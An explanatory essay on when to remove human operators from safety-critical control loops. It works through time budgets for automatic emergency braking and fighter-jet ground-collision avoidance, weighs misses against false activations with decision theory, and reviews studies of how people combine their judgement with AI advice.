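# When to take humans out of the loop: speed, accuracy and situation awareness in safety-critical automation

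## What it means to take a person out of a control loop

An automatic emergency brake slows a car by itself when a crash is about to happen. Its sensors measure the distance to the vehicle or pedestrian ahead and how fast that distance is shrinking. Software then works out whether a collision is imminent. For example, a gap of 20 metres closing at 10 metres a second leaves two seconds before impact. If the driver has not braked, or has braked too gently, the system applies the brakes, measures again, and may release them if the danger has passed. A control loop is a repeating cycle like this one, in which sensing, deciding and acting steer a system.

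Control loops also keep airliners level and nuclear reactors within their limits. Many are safety-critical, meaning that a failure can kill or injure people, and for each one somebody has to decide what part a person should play while it runs. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration required automatic emergency brakes on all new cars and light trucks in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). The agency estimated that the rule would save at least 362 lives a year, mostly by making up for drivers who brake too weakly or not at all.

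### Three positions for the person

A person is *in the loop* when the system cannot act until that person acts or approves. For example, the driver of a car that only sounds a collision warning is in the loop, because the car does not brake until the driver presses the brake pedal.

A person is *on the loop* when the system acts by itself while the person watches and can stop it. Under *UN Regulation No. 152* (2020), an international standard for emergency brakes, the car brakes without the driver's approval, but the driver can cancel the braking by steering or pressing the accelerator hard.

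A function has a *removed operator* when it is designed so that no person has a real-time role in it. For example, a passenger in the back of a driverless taxi has no part in its braking.

These positions describe a system's design, which can overstate how much influence the person has in practice. If a braking event ends before a driver could use the override, the driver is nominally on the loop but cannot affect the braking.

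An operator removed from a control loop is commonly said to be "out of the loop", a phrase with two meanings that are easy to confuse. Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018), in *The "Out-of-the-Loop" concept in automated driving*, found one of its earliest uses in a 1972 patent for automated aircraft control. The patent's inventor, Willard Meilander of Goodyear Aerospace, described a design that left the controller out of the loop while a computer directed the planes. Researchers in the 1970s and 1980s then noticed that pilots who no longer flew by hand were slower to detect changes in how the aircraft responded and recovered from them less well. The phrase came to cover this side effect too. Human-factors researchers now use *out-of-the-loop problem* to mean that a person is still responsible for an automated system but has lost the awareness or skill needed to take over.

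*In, On, and Out of the Loop* (Barshi, 2024) describes someone who fills a coffee machine, sets the timer and goes to bed, and Tesla drivers who have slept while the car held its lane and its distance from the car in front. None of them exercises any control while asleep. The coffee drinker is a removed operator because the machine was not designed on the assumption that its owner would be awake, whereas the sleeping drivers are an instance of the out-of-the-loop problem because the car's designers counted on them.

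Merat and colleagues, a working group of researchers and car makers from Europe, North America and Japan, define a driver's position relative to the control loop by what the driver is actually doing. A driver who monitors the road without steering is on the loop. A driver who does neither is out of it, and so is one who steers without paying attention. A driver can therefore be out of the loop even when the system's design expects them to monitor the road. The group also holds that if the manufacturer never meant anyone to supervise the system, a crash is no longer a human-factors issue. The investigation then has to turn to the machine and the people who built it.

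Barshi thinks that being in the loop is easy for someone who knows the machine, and that being out of it is easy for someone who need not care how the machine behaves. Supervising the machine is harder. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) already described a growing class of jobs that gave operators "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a *Financial Times* column carried by The Straits Times, warns that an illusion of human control can be more dangerous than having no human control. This claim about how people behave as supervisors needs experimental support.

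The supervisor risks losing *situation awareness*. Merat and colleagues use the standard definition by the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, which has three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means, and foreseeing what comes next. A driver may see brake lights ahead (perception), realise that the car in front is making an emergency stop (comprehension), and anticipate that the gap will be gone in two seconds (projection). Each level depends on the one before, so Merat and colleagues hold that monitoring requires the driver both to attend to the road and to grasp how the situation will develop.

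### What stays with people

Taking a person out of a control loop removes them from one role in one function for a limited time. Merat and colleagues describe driving as three nested control loops. In the innermost loop, the driver steers, accelerates and brakes, over milliseconds to seconds. The middle loop is planning manoeuvres such as lane changes, over seconds to minutes, and the outer loop is choosing a destination and route, over minutes to hours. Automatic emergency braking takes over part of the innermost loop for a few seconds. The driver may not control the braking, but still chose the road, speed and following distance that led to it.

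Other people act earlier still. Engineers set the threshold at which the car brakes, regulators set the minimum performance, and mechanics repair the sensor when a warning light comes on. Regulators also limit when the function can be switched off, which moves that decision out of the emergency and into the design of the car. The 2020 UN text allows an off switch, but the driver must take at least two deliberate actions to use it and cannot do so above 10 km/h, and the function must come back on the next time the car starts. NHTSA is stricter and forbids manufacturers to fit a control whose sole purpose is to disable automatic braking, with an exception for law enforcement, though a towing mode may disable it as a side effect.

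People also set the *operating envelope*, the stated conditions in which a system is designed and tested to work. For pedestrians, the UN text requires the brake to be active at least between 20 and 60 km/h. Its performance requirements apply on dry roads, in light of at least 2,000 lux (in effect, daylight), for a pedestrian who crosses at no more than 5 km/h. Even in these conditions, a passenger car travelling at 30 km/h must stop short of the pedestrian, but one travelling at 60 km/h may still hit the pedestrian at 45 km/h. Outside them, the brake may perform worse, but it must not switch off or drastically change its behaviour.

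An envelope can leave out the conditions that matter most. NHTSA reports that 77 percent of pedestrian deaths in the United States happen in the dark, so its rule on automatic emergency braking includes tests in darkness. In November 2026 the agency proposed to move the deadline for large manufacturers from 2029 to 2031. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that the agency cited tests in which current systems performed poorly at high speeds and in low light. The brakes are therefore weakest in roughly the conditions where most pedestrians die, and a single figure for average performance would hide this.

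When a system cannot continue, it should move to a *safe state*, such as a stopped car or a shut-down reactor. This is easy when an emergency brake breaks down, because a warning light comes on and the driver carries on without it. It is harder when the brake works mechanically but the system misidentifies a hazard. The result can be a *false activation*, an automatic intervention when there is no danger, which can itself create danger. Land Line's *NHTSA*, an article in a trucking publication, describes a federal investigation, open since 2023, into 18 complaints about certain Freightliner trucks that braked with no obstacle ahead. Some came to a complete stop in the travel lane, where a standstill may be hazardous even though it would be a safe state at the roadside.

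### Two older ways of dividing the work

*Human engineering for an effective air-navigation and traffic-control system* (Fitts, 1951), a report by American psychologists, was an early attempt to decide which tasks to give to people and which to machines by listing the strengths of each. *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (Cummings, 2014) reproduces a version of the list in which machines are superior in speed, power, consistency, literal memory and deduction, and people in judgement, inductive reasoning and coping with variation. Critics object that such a list encourages engineers to replace people one attribute at a time, as though people and machines were interchangeable. The list is also out of date in rating machines as poor at recognising patterns, since automatic emergency brakes can now recognise pedestrians.

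Cummings, an engineer, prefers to ask how uncertain the situation is. On this view, tasks that people do by trained reflex or by following rules are good candidates for automation if uncertainty is low and the sensors are reliable. Cummings noted in 2014 that cars with radar could already brake for obstacles much more effectively than people, but that the sensing became less reliable in rain and on roads with standing water. The purpose of the operating envelope is then to mark off the conditions in which the designers know enough about the uncertainty to rely on the machine.

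The other classic tool is a ten-step scale of automation from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a study of remotely operated underwater vehicles and manipulators. In Cummings's wording, the computer offers no help at level 1, proposes options at levels 2 to 4, and acts only with approval at level 5. All of these levels keep the person in the loop. At level 6 the person has a limited time to veto, which is a form of being on the loop. At levels 7 to 9 the computer acts first. It always tells the person afterwards at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10 it acts without regard to the person, and the operator is out of the loop.

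The UN emergency brake's level of automation depends on how early the system can foresee a crash. When the car is closing on another too fast for the brake alone to prevent the crash, and the system can foresee this early enough, it must warn the driver at least 0.8 seconds before braking, which is level 6 with a very short veto. When the danger appears too suddenly, the system warns the driver on detection and may brake at once. This is closer to level 7, although the driver can still interrupt the braking. Cummings points out that the scale was never a rigid design rule. It describes degrees of authority, and designers need separate reasons for choosing between them.

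### The argument for removal

The case for removing the operator rests on premises, any of which may be false for a given function:

1. The machine can act in the time available when a person cannot, or it makes fewer harmful errors than a person would.
2. A person who supervises the machine does not repair its errors, or repairs fewer than he or she adds.
3. When the machine fails, something other than that person can contain the harm.

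Even when a machine outperforms a person, the two together may do better than the machine alone, because they may err in different cases. Cummings gives the example of the airliner that landed on the Hudson River in 2009 after its engines failed. The captain judged that the river was a better choice than a nearby airport, and the flight computers held the glide speed and pitch that pilots find difficult to maintain by hand. Comparing the captain and the computers on either task would have shown which was better at it, but would have been a poor guide to whether the flight needed both.

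How much evidence the second premise needs depends on the reason for accepting the first. If the machine is needed because no person could act in time, a supervisor cannot correct its errors in that time either, so the second premise follows almost automatically. If the machine is only more accurate, and there is time to check it, the second premise needs separate evidence. An argument that removes people from a whole function because one part of it requires speed probably lacks that evidence for the other parts.

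Two machines with the same error rate can differ greatly in how safe they are to leave alone, because the harm from one machine's errors may be better contained. An emergency brake that misses an obstacle leaves the driver about as safe as one without the system, so long as the driver has not come to rely on it. A false activation at motorway speed endangers people in the following cars, who never chose the system.

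The premises lead to seven tests. It makes sense to take them in order, because there is little reason to go on if a person performs the function in time and with fewer errors than the machine. The first test, time, compares how long the danger allows with how long a person needs. The second compares the errors of the person, the machine and the two together. The third is supervision, for which there is evidence from both experiments and accidents. The fourth, authority, is how much say to leave with a person, from approval through veto to none. The fifth, exceptions, covers decisions that a person should keep even if a machine performs well. The sixth, fallback, covers cases the machine cannot handle. The seventh, evidence, is how much proof is enough before removing the operator.

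These tests are hardest to pass for weapons, cyber defence and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own). The column in The Straits Times describes military systems that cut the time needed to find and strike a target from hours to minutes or even seconds. The argument from speed is strongest at that pace, but the decision to strike is also one that many people would least like to hand over.

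## Comparing the time available with the time a person needs

The *time budget* is the time between the first detectable sign of danger and the last moment at which action still helps. If a person needs longer than that to respond, they cannot perform the function, however skilled or careful they are, and asking for their approval only adds delay.

### Building a time budget

To build a time budget, an engineer starts from the harm and works backwards. A car needs distance to stop, so braking must begin well before the moment of impact to prevent a collision. A diving aircraft keeps losing height while its nose comes up. Only the time left after allowing for the machine's movement is available for detecting, understanding, deciding and acting.

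The engineer then estimates how long a person takes over those four steps. The average is a poor guide, because if the average driver only just responds in the time available, roughly half of drivers do not. People also tend to be tired, distracted or overloaded in emergencies, and someone who has stopped paying attention must first regain awareness. American highway engineers allow for this by assuming a reaction time of 2.5 seconds, meant to cover more than nine drivers in ten, when they decide how far ahead a driver must be able to see.

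Take a car travelling at 100 km/h, or 27.8 metres a second, when an obstacle appears 60 metres ahead. The brakes slow the car by 8 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road. If v is the speed, t the delay before braking and a the deceleration, the distance needed to stop is:

vt + v²/2a

The second term, the braking distance, is 48 metres whoever applies the brakes. That leaves 12 metres, which the car covers in 0.42 seconds, so the brakes must engage within that time to avoid a collision. A driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds travels 42 metres before the brakes engage, needs 90 metres to stop, and hits the obstacle at about 79 km/h. An automatic system with a delay of 0.3 seconds stops the car in about 57 metres.

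The driver has more time to reduce the harm than to stop the car. Without braking, the car would reach the obstacle after 2.2 seconds, so the driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds is too late to stop but still removes 38 percent of the car's kinetic energy. An analyst therefore has to define "still helps" before calling a person too slow.

The result also depends on the assumptions, as the table shows. Each row changes one of them and keeps the rest.

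| Assumption changed | Driver, 1.5 s delay | System, 0.3 s delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | Hits at 79 km/h | Stops |
| Driver takes 2.5 s | Hits at 100 km/h | Stops |
| System takes 1 s | Hits at 79 km/h | Hits at 58 km/h |
| Slippery road, braking at 4 m/s² | Hits at 90 km/h | Hits at 68 km/h |
| Obstacle appears at 40 m | Hits at 100 km/h | Hits at 59 km/h |
| Obstacle appears at 100 m | Stops | Stops |
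| Car travels at 50 km/h | Stops | Stops |

The system reacts 1.2 seconds sooner than the driver, which shortens the stopping distance by 33 metres. This prevents a crash only if the obstacle comes into view between 57 and 90 metres ahead. At shorter distances both crash, though the system does so at a lower speed, and beyond 90 metres the driver can stop without help.

The 0.3-second assumption most favours the machine, since the system must recognise the obstacle and build up brake pressure in that time. Waiting to be sure reduces the system's advantage, but without waiting it will sometimes brake when nothing is in the way. Land Line reports that truck drivers have told US regulators about braking triggered by an overpass's shadow or by a guardrail on a curve.

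An earlier warning could also give the person enough time. In Austin three years ago, a FedEx cargo plane landing in fog nearly struck a Southwest Airlines jet on the same runway. Last autumn Honeywell recreated the event with software that warns pilots directly of traffic on the runway. AviationPros' *This New Tech Could Help Prevent Future Runway Crashes* reports that the software would have given the FedEx crew 28 more seconds. With that much notice, the crew would not need a machine to act for them.

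Such a warning may not have helped at LaGuardia airport in March 2026, when a plane struck a fire truck and both pilots died. A controller cleared the truck to cross only 12 seconds before the plane touched down, and began calling for the truck to stop when the plane was already on the ground.

### Emergency braking and the modelled human driver

The American rule on automatic emergency braking, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, sets speeds for both kinds of budget. According to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, a car must be able to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph (100 km/h, the speed in the worked example). The brakes must also engage when a collision is imminent, at up to 90 mph (145 km/h) for a vehicle and 45 mph (72 km/h) for a pedestrian. At the top of those ranges, the system may only be able to make the crash less severe.

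The rule is in effect, but carmakers do not yet have to comply. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, an industry group, challenged it in a federal appeals court in January 2025, and the court has kept the case on hold since February 2025 while the government reviews the rule. NHTSA's proposed two-year delay would also give small manufacturers until September 2032 instead of 2030. FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years* presents the delay as settled, but the original deadlines stand until the agency adopts the delay.

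The agency does not dispute that machines brake sooner than people. Its notice, quoted by Land Line, attributes the postponement to "uncertainty in whether the fleet can comply", and the agency fears that manufacturers would be unable to sell cars that fall short. Nearly all new cars already have some form of automatic braking, so the postponement concerns how well it must work. The dispute supports the conclusion from the table that a short delay before braking helps little if the system recognises the obstacle late.

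It is also hard to estimate what a person would have done, as a collision in Santa Monica, California, shows. On 23 January 2026, during the morning drop-off, a driverless Waymo taxi struck a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked car near an elementary school. The child had minor injuries. Waymo says the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and estimates from its peer-reviewed model that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

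The comparison can isolate reaction time because the modelled human driver is in the same place at the same speed. If both brake at 8 m/s², the gap between 6 and 14 mph corresponds to the human starting to brake about a quarter of a second after the machine. That advantage is plausible, and it is valuable because a pedestrian's risk of injury climbs steeply with impact speed. The modelled driver is also fully attentive, which many real drivers are not, so the comparison favours people in this respect.

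The model's assumption that a human would have been travelling at the same speed may matter more. A careful driver might not have passed double-parked cars outside a school at 17 mph. By the same arithmetic, a driver with the model's slower reaction who had been travelling at 12 mph would have stopped before reaching the child. The investigation that NHTSA opened in the US after the crash accordingly covers whether the car showed appropriate caution, given the school, the hour and the children nearby. Comparison with a modelled human can show that the machine reacted faster once the child appeared, but not that a person would have got into the same emergency. The model also represents a wide range of drivers with a single figure.

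### A fighter jet that pulls itself up

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, takes control of a fighter jet that is about to fly into the ground and hands it back once the danger has passed. Shapiro, in *Point of Recovery*, describes how it saved an F-16 student who lost consciousness when a turn of more than 8 g drained the blood from his brain. The jet fell from an altitude of more than three miles to below 4,400 feet while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. With less than four seconds before impact, the system rolled the jet upright, pulled it into a 5 g climb and levelled it off.

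The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025) gives the average length of such a blackout as 12 seconds, followed by 15 seconds of recovery. A person who needs 27 seconds could not have acted in the four seconds available, even with a warning.

Even conscious pilots fly sound aircraft into the ground because they misjudge which way is up or fix their attention on a target. The US Air Force lost 34 F-16s this way between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths, according to DefenceTalk's *Partnership refines, integrates life-saving auto collision avoidance technology* (2012). Engineers had a working version of Auto GCAS in the early 1990s, but the Air Force halted the programme. When Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, reviewed it in 2003, he found that the accident study behind the decision had left out flying hours, which are needed to calculate accident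 rates. Shapiro reports that after adding them, Mapes concluded that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft came from pilots being incapacitated or reacting too slowly to miss the ground, rather than from combat or mechanical failure.

Earlier systems relied on warnings, and *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) gives reasons why these fell short. Warnings are prone to false alarms, so pilots come to distrust them. An unconscious pilot cannot respond to a warning, and a disoriented pilot may misread it or fly the wrong escape maneuver.

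Auto GCAS locates the aircraft using satellite positioning and its other instruments, and looks up the height of the land ahead in an onboard digital map. It continuously predicts the aircraft's path, allowing for the height the jet will lose during the recovery, and compares that path with a profile of the terrain. When the predicted path touches the profile, the autopilot rolls the wings level and pulls up at about 5 g until the aircraft is clear.

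The designers made the system wait rather than act as early as possible. They ranked preventing collisions third among its requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. Fighter pilots dive at targets and fly low through valleys on purpose, and an unwanted pull-up there could ruin an attack or endanger the jet. Pilots can also switch the system off, so if it annoyed them it would soon go unused.

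To find out how late an automatic recovery had to be to avoid annoying pilots, the team had pilots fly towards terrain in various conditions and pull up by hand when they reached their own limit of comfort. The pilots then rated their anxiety to show whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to. Lyons and colleagues call the interval in which the system must act a "nuisance budget". It starts when an automatic recovery would no longer annoy the pilot and ends when the hardest possible recovery would only just clear the ground.

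Earlier efforts had measured the margin as height above the ground. Time is the better measure because 500 feet may be plenty in level flight but far too little in a steep dive. Air Force test crews also grade their dives by time. They treat a dive as high risk if it leaves less than 2.5 seconds to notice an error, and below 1.5 seconds they require a proven automatic recovery.

Waiting also prevents most conflicts between pilot and machine. By the time the system acts, an alert pilot who meant to pull up would already have done so, and a pilot who has not is probably unaware of the ground or unable to respond. The system can therefore rely on the lack of a response in the time available, without having to judge the pilot's state of mind.

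A pilot can still interfere with an automatic recovery. NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, recounts that an early test team let the pilot override the recovery at any time, then found that pushing the wrong way for 0.3 seconds lost hundreds of feet. The NASA engineer Mark Skoog concluded that total override meant less protection. The F-16 system still lets the pilot end a recovery, which preserves the pilot's authority but reduces the margin somewhat.

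Shapiro reports that the test programme that ended in 2010 made 103 flights and 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure. DefenceTalk gives more than 2,000 automatic recoveries for the same year's project, perhaps because it counts differently. Either figure is impressive for a manoeuvre that must work at the last moment, but test pilots had entered those dives on purpose, in an aircraft whose systems were working. According to Lyons and colleagues, the design goal was a system that could have prevented up to 98 percent of past ground collisions, so the designers expected some that it could not stop.

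Lockheed Martin's *Saving the Good Guys with Auto GCAS Technology* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s in service since late 2014. The company repeated that count as "at least" 13 pilots and 12 jets when it announced the system's sale to Israel in December 2026, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. The figure is probably out of date, because The Aviationist cites an Air Force count from 2022 that already had 12 F-16s, plus three F-22s.

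Any such count also depends on a judgement about what would have happened without the system. In the student's case, the instructor could not tell at first whether the system or the student, regaining consciousness, had pulled the jet out, and found out only from the recording of the cockpit display. Even so, the saves exceed the Air Force's 2012 projection of 10 lives saved over the remaining life of the F-16 fleet.

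The US Navy took up the technology much later. It asked for $18 million for the work in its 2026 budget and told Congress that the system "could have prevented multiple fatal F/A-18 mishaps" over two decades, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing F/A-18 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Makes Strides* (2025).

The Navy developed a related system called ATAWS for its older Hornets, which are flown mainly by the Marine Corps. It sounds warnings first, and if the pilot does not respond, it levels the wings and brings the jet up. Briggs (2026), in *Test Squadrons Prove ATAWS Ready for Legacy Hornet Fleet*, describes 64 test flights between 2023 and 2025. Sixteen of them only checked that the system would not activate unnecessarily over desert and mountains. The Navy planned to start fitting ATAWS in 2026. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that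 the Navy will later install Auto GCAS on the newer Super Hornets and on Growlers, their electronic-warfare version.

### When the person cannot act at all

An unconscious pilot cannot respond, however much time is available. Garmin Autoland, an emergency system for small aircraft, handles this case when the aircraft is not yet close to the ground. Once a passenger presses a button, or the system detects signs that the pilot may be incapacitated, it chooses an airport, announces the emergency by radio, flies there, lands and stops the aircraft. The system is used because, on a flight with one pilot, there may be nobody else on board who can land. Its speed is not the reason, since the flight may last many more minutes.

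Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure over Colorado. A pilot in thin air can lose useful consciousness within minutes, or much faster at airliner heights, often without noticing the lack of oxygen. The system switched itself on and landed the aircraft safely near Denver. The operator later said that both pilots had put on oxygen masks, stayed conscious and chosen to leave the system on because of the cloud, icing and mountains around them, although early accounts had suggested that they passed out.

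The landing shows that Autoland can complete a real emergency flight, but the pilots were on the loop throughout and could have taken over. It also shows how hard it is for a machine to detect whether a person can act. Low cabin pressure is a good reason to suspect that pilots are in trouble, but it is not proof. This uncertainty does little harm with Autoland, because a conscious crew has time to switch the system off, and landing unnecessarily is far better than failing to land when the crew is incapacitated.

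### When the answer changes with the seconds left

For some functions, whether a person or a machine decides better changes from one moment to the next. The Japanese engineer Toshiyuki Inagaki analysed one such case, an engine failure during an airliner's take-off run. Below the take-off decision speed, known as V1, the crew should abandon the take-off because enough runway remains to stop. From V1 onwards they should continue, because the aircraft may no longer be able to stop on the runway but can climb on its remaining engines.

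The rule may be harder to automate than it sounds, because the alarm may be false and the pilot may have evidence that the computer lacks, such as a bang, a swerve or the feel of a burst tyre. Weighing that evidence takes time. As a rough illustration, suppose that the aircraft gains 4 knots every second and that V1 is 140 knots. An alarm at 100 knots leaves the pilot ten seconds to think, while one at 136 knots leaves one second. A pilot who hesitates at 136 knots and then brakes may run off the end of the runway, which can be worse than braking or continuing the takeoff immediately.

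Inagaki compared the expected losses when the pilot decides with those when the computer does. In his model, the pilot should decide when the aircraft is far below V1, and the computer should have the authority to decide and act close to V1, where a pilot may hesitate. At speeds in between, who should decide depended on the situation, including how trustworthy the alarm was.

This is an argument against both common rules, that a person must always have the last word and that a function should be either automatic or manual. Its weakness is that the speed at which authority should change hands depends on estimates of how often alarms are false, how long pilots hesitate and how bad each outcome would be. A handover at a speed the crew cannot easily predict may itself confuse them. On airliners today, the captain still makes the decision.

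Nuclear power stations are designed so that an emergency shutdown does not depend on operators acting quickly. Sensors measure quantities such as the reactor's power and the pressure of its cooling water. When enough of them show that a limit has been crossed, the protection system shuts the reactor down automatically. In a common type of reactor, the control rods drop into the core within a few seconds. Operators can also order a shutdown themselves.

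A reactor remains dangerous after shutdown because its fuel keeps producing heat. In a reactor that generates 3,000 megawatts of heat at full power, the fuel still gives off roughly 200 megawatts just after shutdown and about 40 megawatts one hour later. Pumps and valves must therefore start cooling the core automatically. People then diagnose what went wrong, choose among procedures and bring the plant to a stable condition.

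Designers in many countries follow a 30-minute convention: in the safety analysis, they assume that operators do nothing useful for the first half hour after an accident begins, and they must show that the plant stays within its limits anyway. Operators may act sooner, but designers cannot count on it in the analysis. This is a strict way to allow for the slowest crew in the worst conditions. Some regulators accept a shorter time for a particular action if the plant can demonstrate that its crews perform it reliably.

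Engineers also have to build the half hour into the plant, with tanks large enough and automatic pumps reliable enough to keep the core cool while the crew works out what has happened. If the analysis shows that a person would have to open a valve after five minutes, the designers can automate the valve, or they can keep the decision with a person by adding enough water to extend the five minutes to thirty.

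## Comparing the errors of the person, the machine and the two together

A reactor crew with half an hour to open a valve has enough time to act, and so does a radiologist with all afternoon to read a scan. Speed is no reason to remove the person from such functions, so the decision depends on whether the person or the machine makes fewer harmful errors. Either can fail to act on a danger (a miss) or act when there is none (a false activation). Reducing misses usually means accepting more false activations, so a designer needs a way to weigh one against the other.

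### Weighing misses against false activations

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed a criterion from decision theory. The designer estimates how often the person and the machine would each miss a failure or raise a false alarm, how likely a failure is, and what right and wrong decisions are worth. The task then goes to whichever has the better expected result. A simple version, which counts only the cost of errors, gives the expected loss on each occasion:

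loss = p(1 − H)·C_miss + (1 − p)·F·C_false

Here p is the chance of danger on a given occasion. The hit rate H is the share of dangerous occasions on which the person or machine acts, and the false-activation rate F is the share of safe occasions on which they act. C_miss and C_false are the costs of a miss and of a false activation.

In this invented example, danger arises on one in 1,000 occasions, and a miss causes a loss of 10,000 units. The machine has a hit rate of 0.98 and a false-activation rate of 0.01. The person has a hit rate of 0.90 and a false-activation rate of 0.002. The table gives the number of errors in 100,000 occasions, 100 of them dangerous, and the average loss per occasion.

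| Who decides | Misses | False activations | Loss if a false activation costs 10 | Loss if it costs 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 2 | 999 | 0.30 | 2.20 |
| Person | 10 | 200 | 1.02 | 1.40 |
| Nobody ever acts | 100 | 0 | 10.00 | 10.00 |

Never acting produces the fewest errors, 100 against 210 for the person and 1,001 for the machine, but it is by far the worst choice once errors are weighted by the harm they do. The machine is best if a false activation does little harm, and the person is best if it does a lot.

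The break-even point comes from setting the two losses equal:

C_miss / C_false = ((1 − p)/p) × (difference in F)/(difference in H)

In the example this ratio is 999 × 0.008/0.08, or about 100. The machine is the better choice if a miss is more than about 100 times as bad as a false activation, which with these numbers means a false activation must cost less than about 100. The ratio is useful because people who would refuse to put a price on a death may still be able to judge whether a missed pedestrian is 100 times as bad as a needless stop.

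The chance of danger matters as much as the severity of each error. With a false activation set at 200, the person does better when danger arises once in 1,000 occasions, but the machine does better when it arises more than about once in 500. The same emergency brake could therefore be worth having on a busy shopping street and a nuisance on an empty motorway, even if it recognises obstacles equally well in both. This is a reason to do the calculation separately for each part of the operating envelope.

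The designer can also change H and F by changing how much evidence the machine needs before it acts. Suppose a stricter threshold lowers the machine's hit rate to 0.95 and its false-activation rate to 0.002. At a cost of 200, its loss falls from 2.20 to 0.90, which is lower than the person's. A comparison at a single threshold can therefore reject a machine that would beat the person at a better threshold.

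The losses assigned to each outcome are probably the hardest inputs to defend. A false activation does harm beyond the event itself if it leads people to switch the system off, as the designers of Auto GCAS feared pilots would. Expected loss also treats one disaster with a loss of 10,000 as equal to 10,000 nuisances with a loss of 1 each. Sheridan and Parasuraman discuss criteria other than expected value, and a designer who fears one outcome most might reasonably cap its probability and then minimise the expected loss within that limit.

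### Whether a supervisor adds anything

Many designers avoid choosing between the person and the machine by letting the machine act while a person watches. Whether this helps depends on how well the person corrects the machine's errors and leaves its correct actions alone.

Suppose that the machine errs in a share e of its decisions. The supervisor catches a share c of those errors, and wrongly overrides a share w of the correct actions. Without the supervisor the error rate is e. With the supervisor it is e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w. Supervision therefore reduces errors only if:

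e·c > (1 − e)·w

Suppose a supervisor catches half of the machine's errors. If the machine errs in 1 percent of decisions, supervision reduces total errors only if the supervisor wrongly overrides less than about 0.5 percent of correct actions, or one in 200. If the machine errs in 0.1 percent, the limit is about 0.05 percent, or one in 2,000. A supervisor who reduced errors with an older machine can therefore increase them with a more accurate one without performing any worse. The limit would fall further if the supervisor also caught a smaller share of errors because they were rarer.

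Supervision can still reduce the overall loss when the errors it prevents do more harm than those it adds. In the invented example, suppose that a supervisor cancels half of the machine's false activations and, by mistake, 2 percent of its correct ones. Over 100,000 occasions, this prevents about 500 false activations and causes about two more misses. If each false activation counts as a loss of 200, the average loss per occasion falls from 2.20 to about 1.4. If each counts as 10, the average rises from 0.30 to 0.45, because the two extra misses add more loss than preventing 500 false activations removes.

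Estimates of c and w from real decisions are not encouraging. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed over 41,000 human decisions from ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting lesions during a colonoscopy and recognising faked videos. An AI gave advice and a person made the final choice. The AI was right in 77 percent of cases. When it contradicted a person's own judgement, people adopted its answer only 34 percent of the time if it was right, and kept their own correct answer 80 percent of the time if it was wrong.

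People were thus fairly good at resisting bad advice, but they resisted good advice too. Correct advice contradicted them in 21 percent of all cases and wrong advice in 13 percent. In every 100 cases, they rejected about 14 correct answers and about 10 wrong ones. In the terms of the condition above, c was about 45 percent and w about 18 percent, but at that error rate supervision would help only if w were below about 13 to 14 percent. This is rough arithmetic on averages, and in some datasets people with advice did beat the AI. On average, though, giving people the final decision seems to have reduced the number of correct answers by a few in every hundred cases.

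The same researchers tested another arrangement, in which a person and the AI judge each case separately. If they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. This was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The second person sided with a correct AI 71 percent of the time, about twice as often as people given advice deferred to one. However, the method needed a second opinion in 22 to 49 percent of cases and protected less well against the AI's mistakes. By the same rough arithmetic, it is about as accurate as the AI working alone. It could suit a hospital, but not an emergency brake, which has to act before a second person could respond.

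In ordinary use, c and w also drift. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30 percent of the clots the AI reported at first, and 12 percent by the second year, though some still rejected half and others accepted nearly everything. The falling rejection rate could mean that the radiologists had learned to trust correct findings (a lower w) or that they had stopped checking (a lower c). Telling these apart requires knowing which of the rejected findings were real.

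### What experiments on people and AI have found

The broadest evidence on combining people and AI comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which collected 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023 and gave 370 effect sizes, expressed as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores.

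On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23, 95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), but much better than people alone (g = 0.64). Someone who compares only people with and without the AI will therefore see a large improvement, and may not learn that the AI would have done even better alone.

The average hides large differences. When people alone did better than the AI alone, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI alone did better, the combination was worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). In one experiment that used the same design on several tasks, people scored 81 percent at recognising birds, the AI 73 percent and the two together 90 percent. At detecting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 percent, the AI 73 percent and the two together 69 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also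 good at knowing when to trust themselves. If so, people add most on the tasks they already do well, where there is least reason to remove them.

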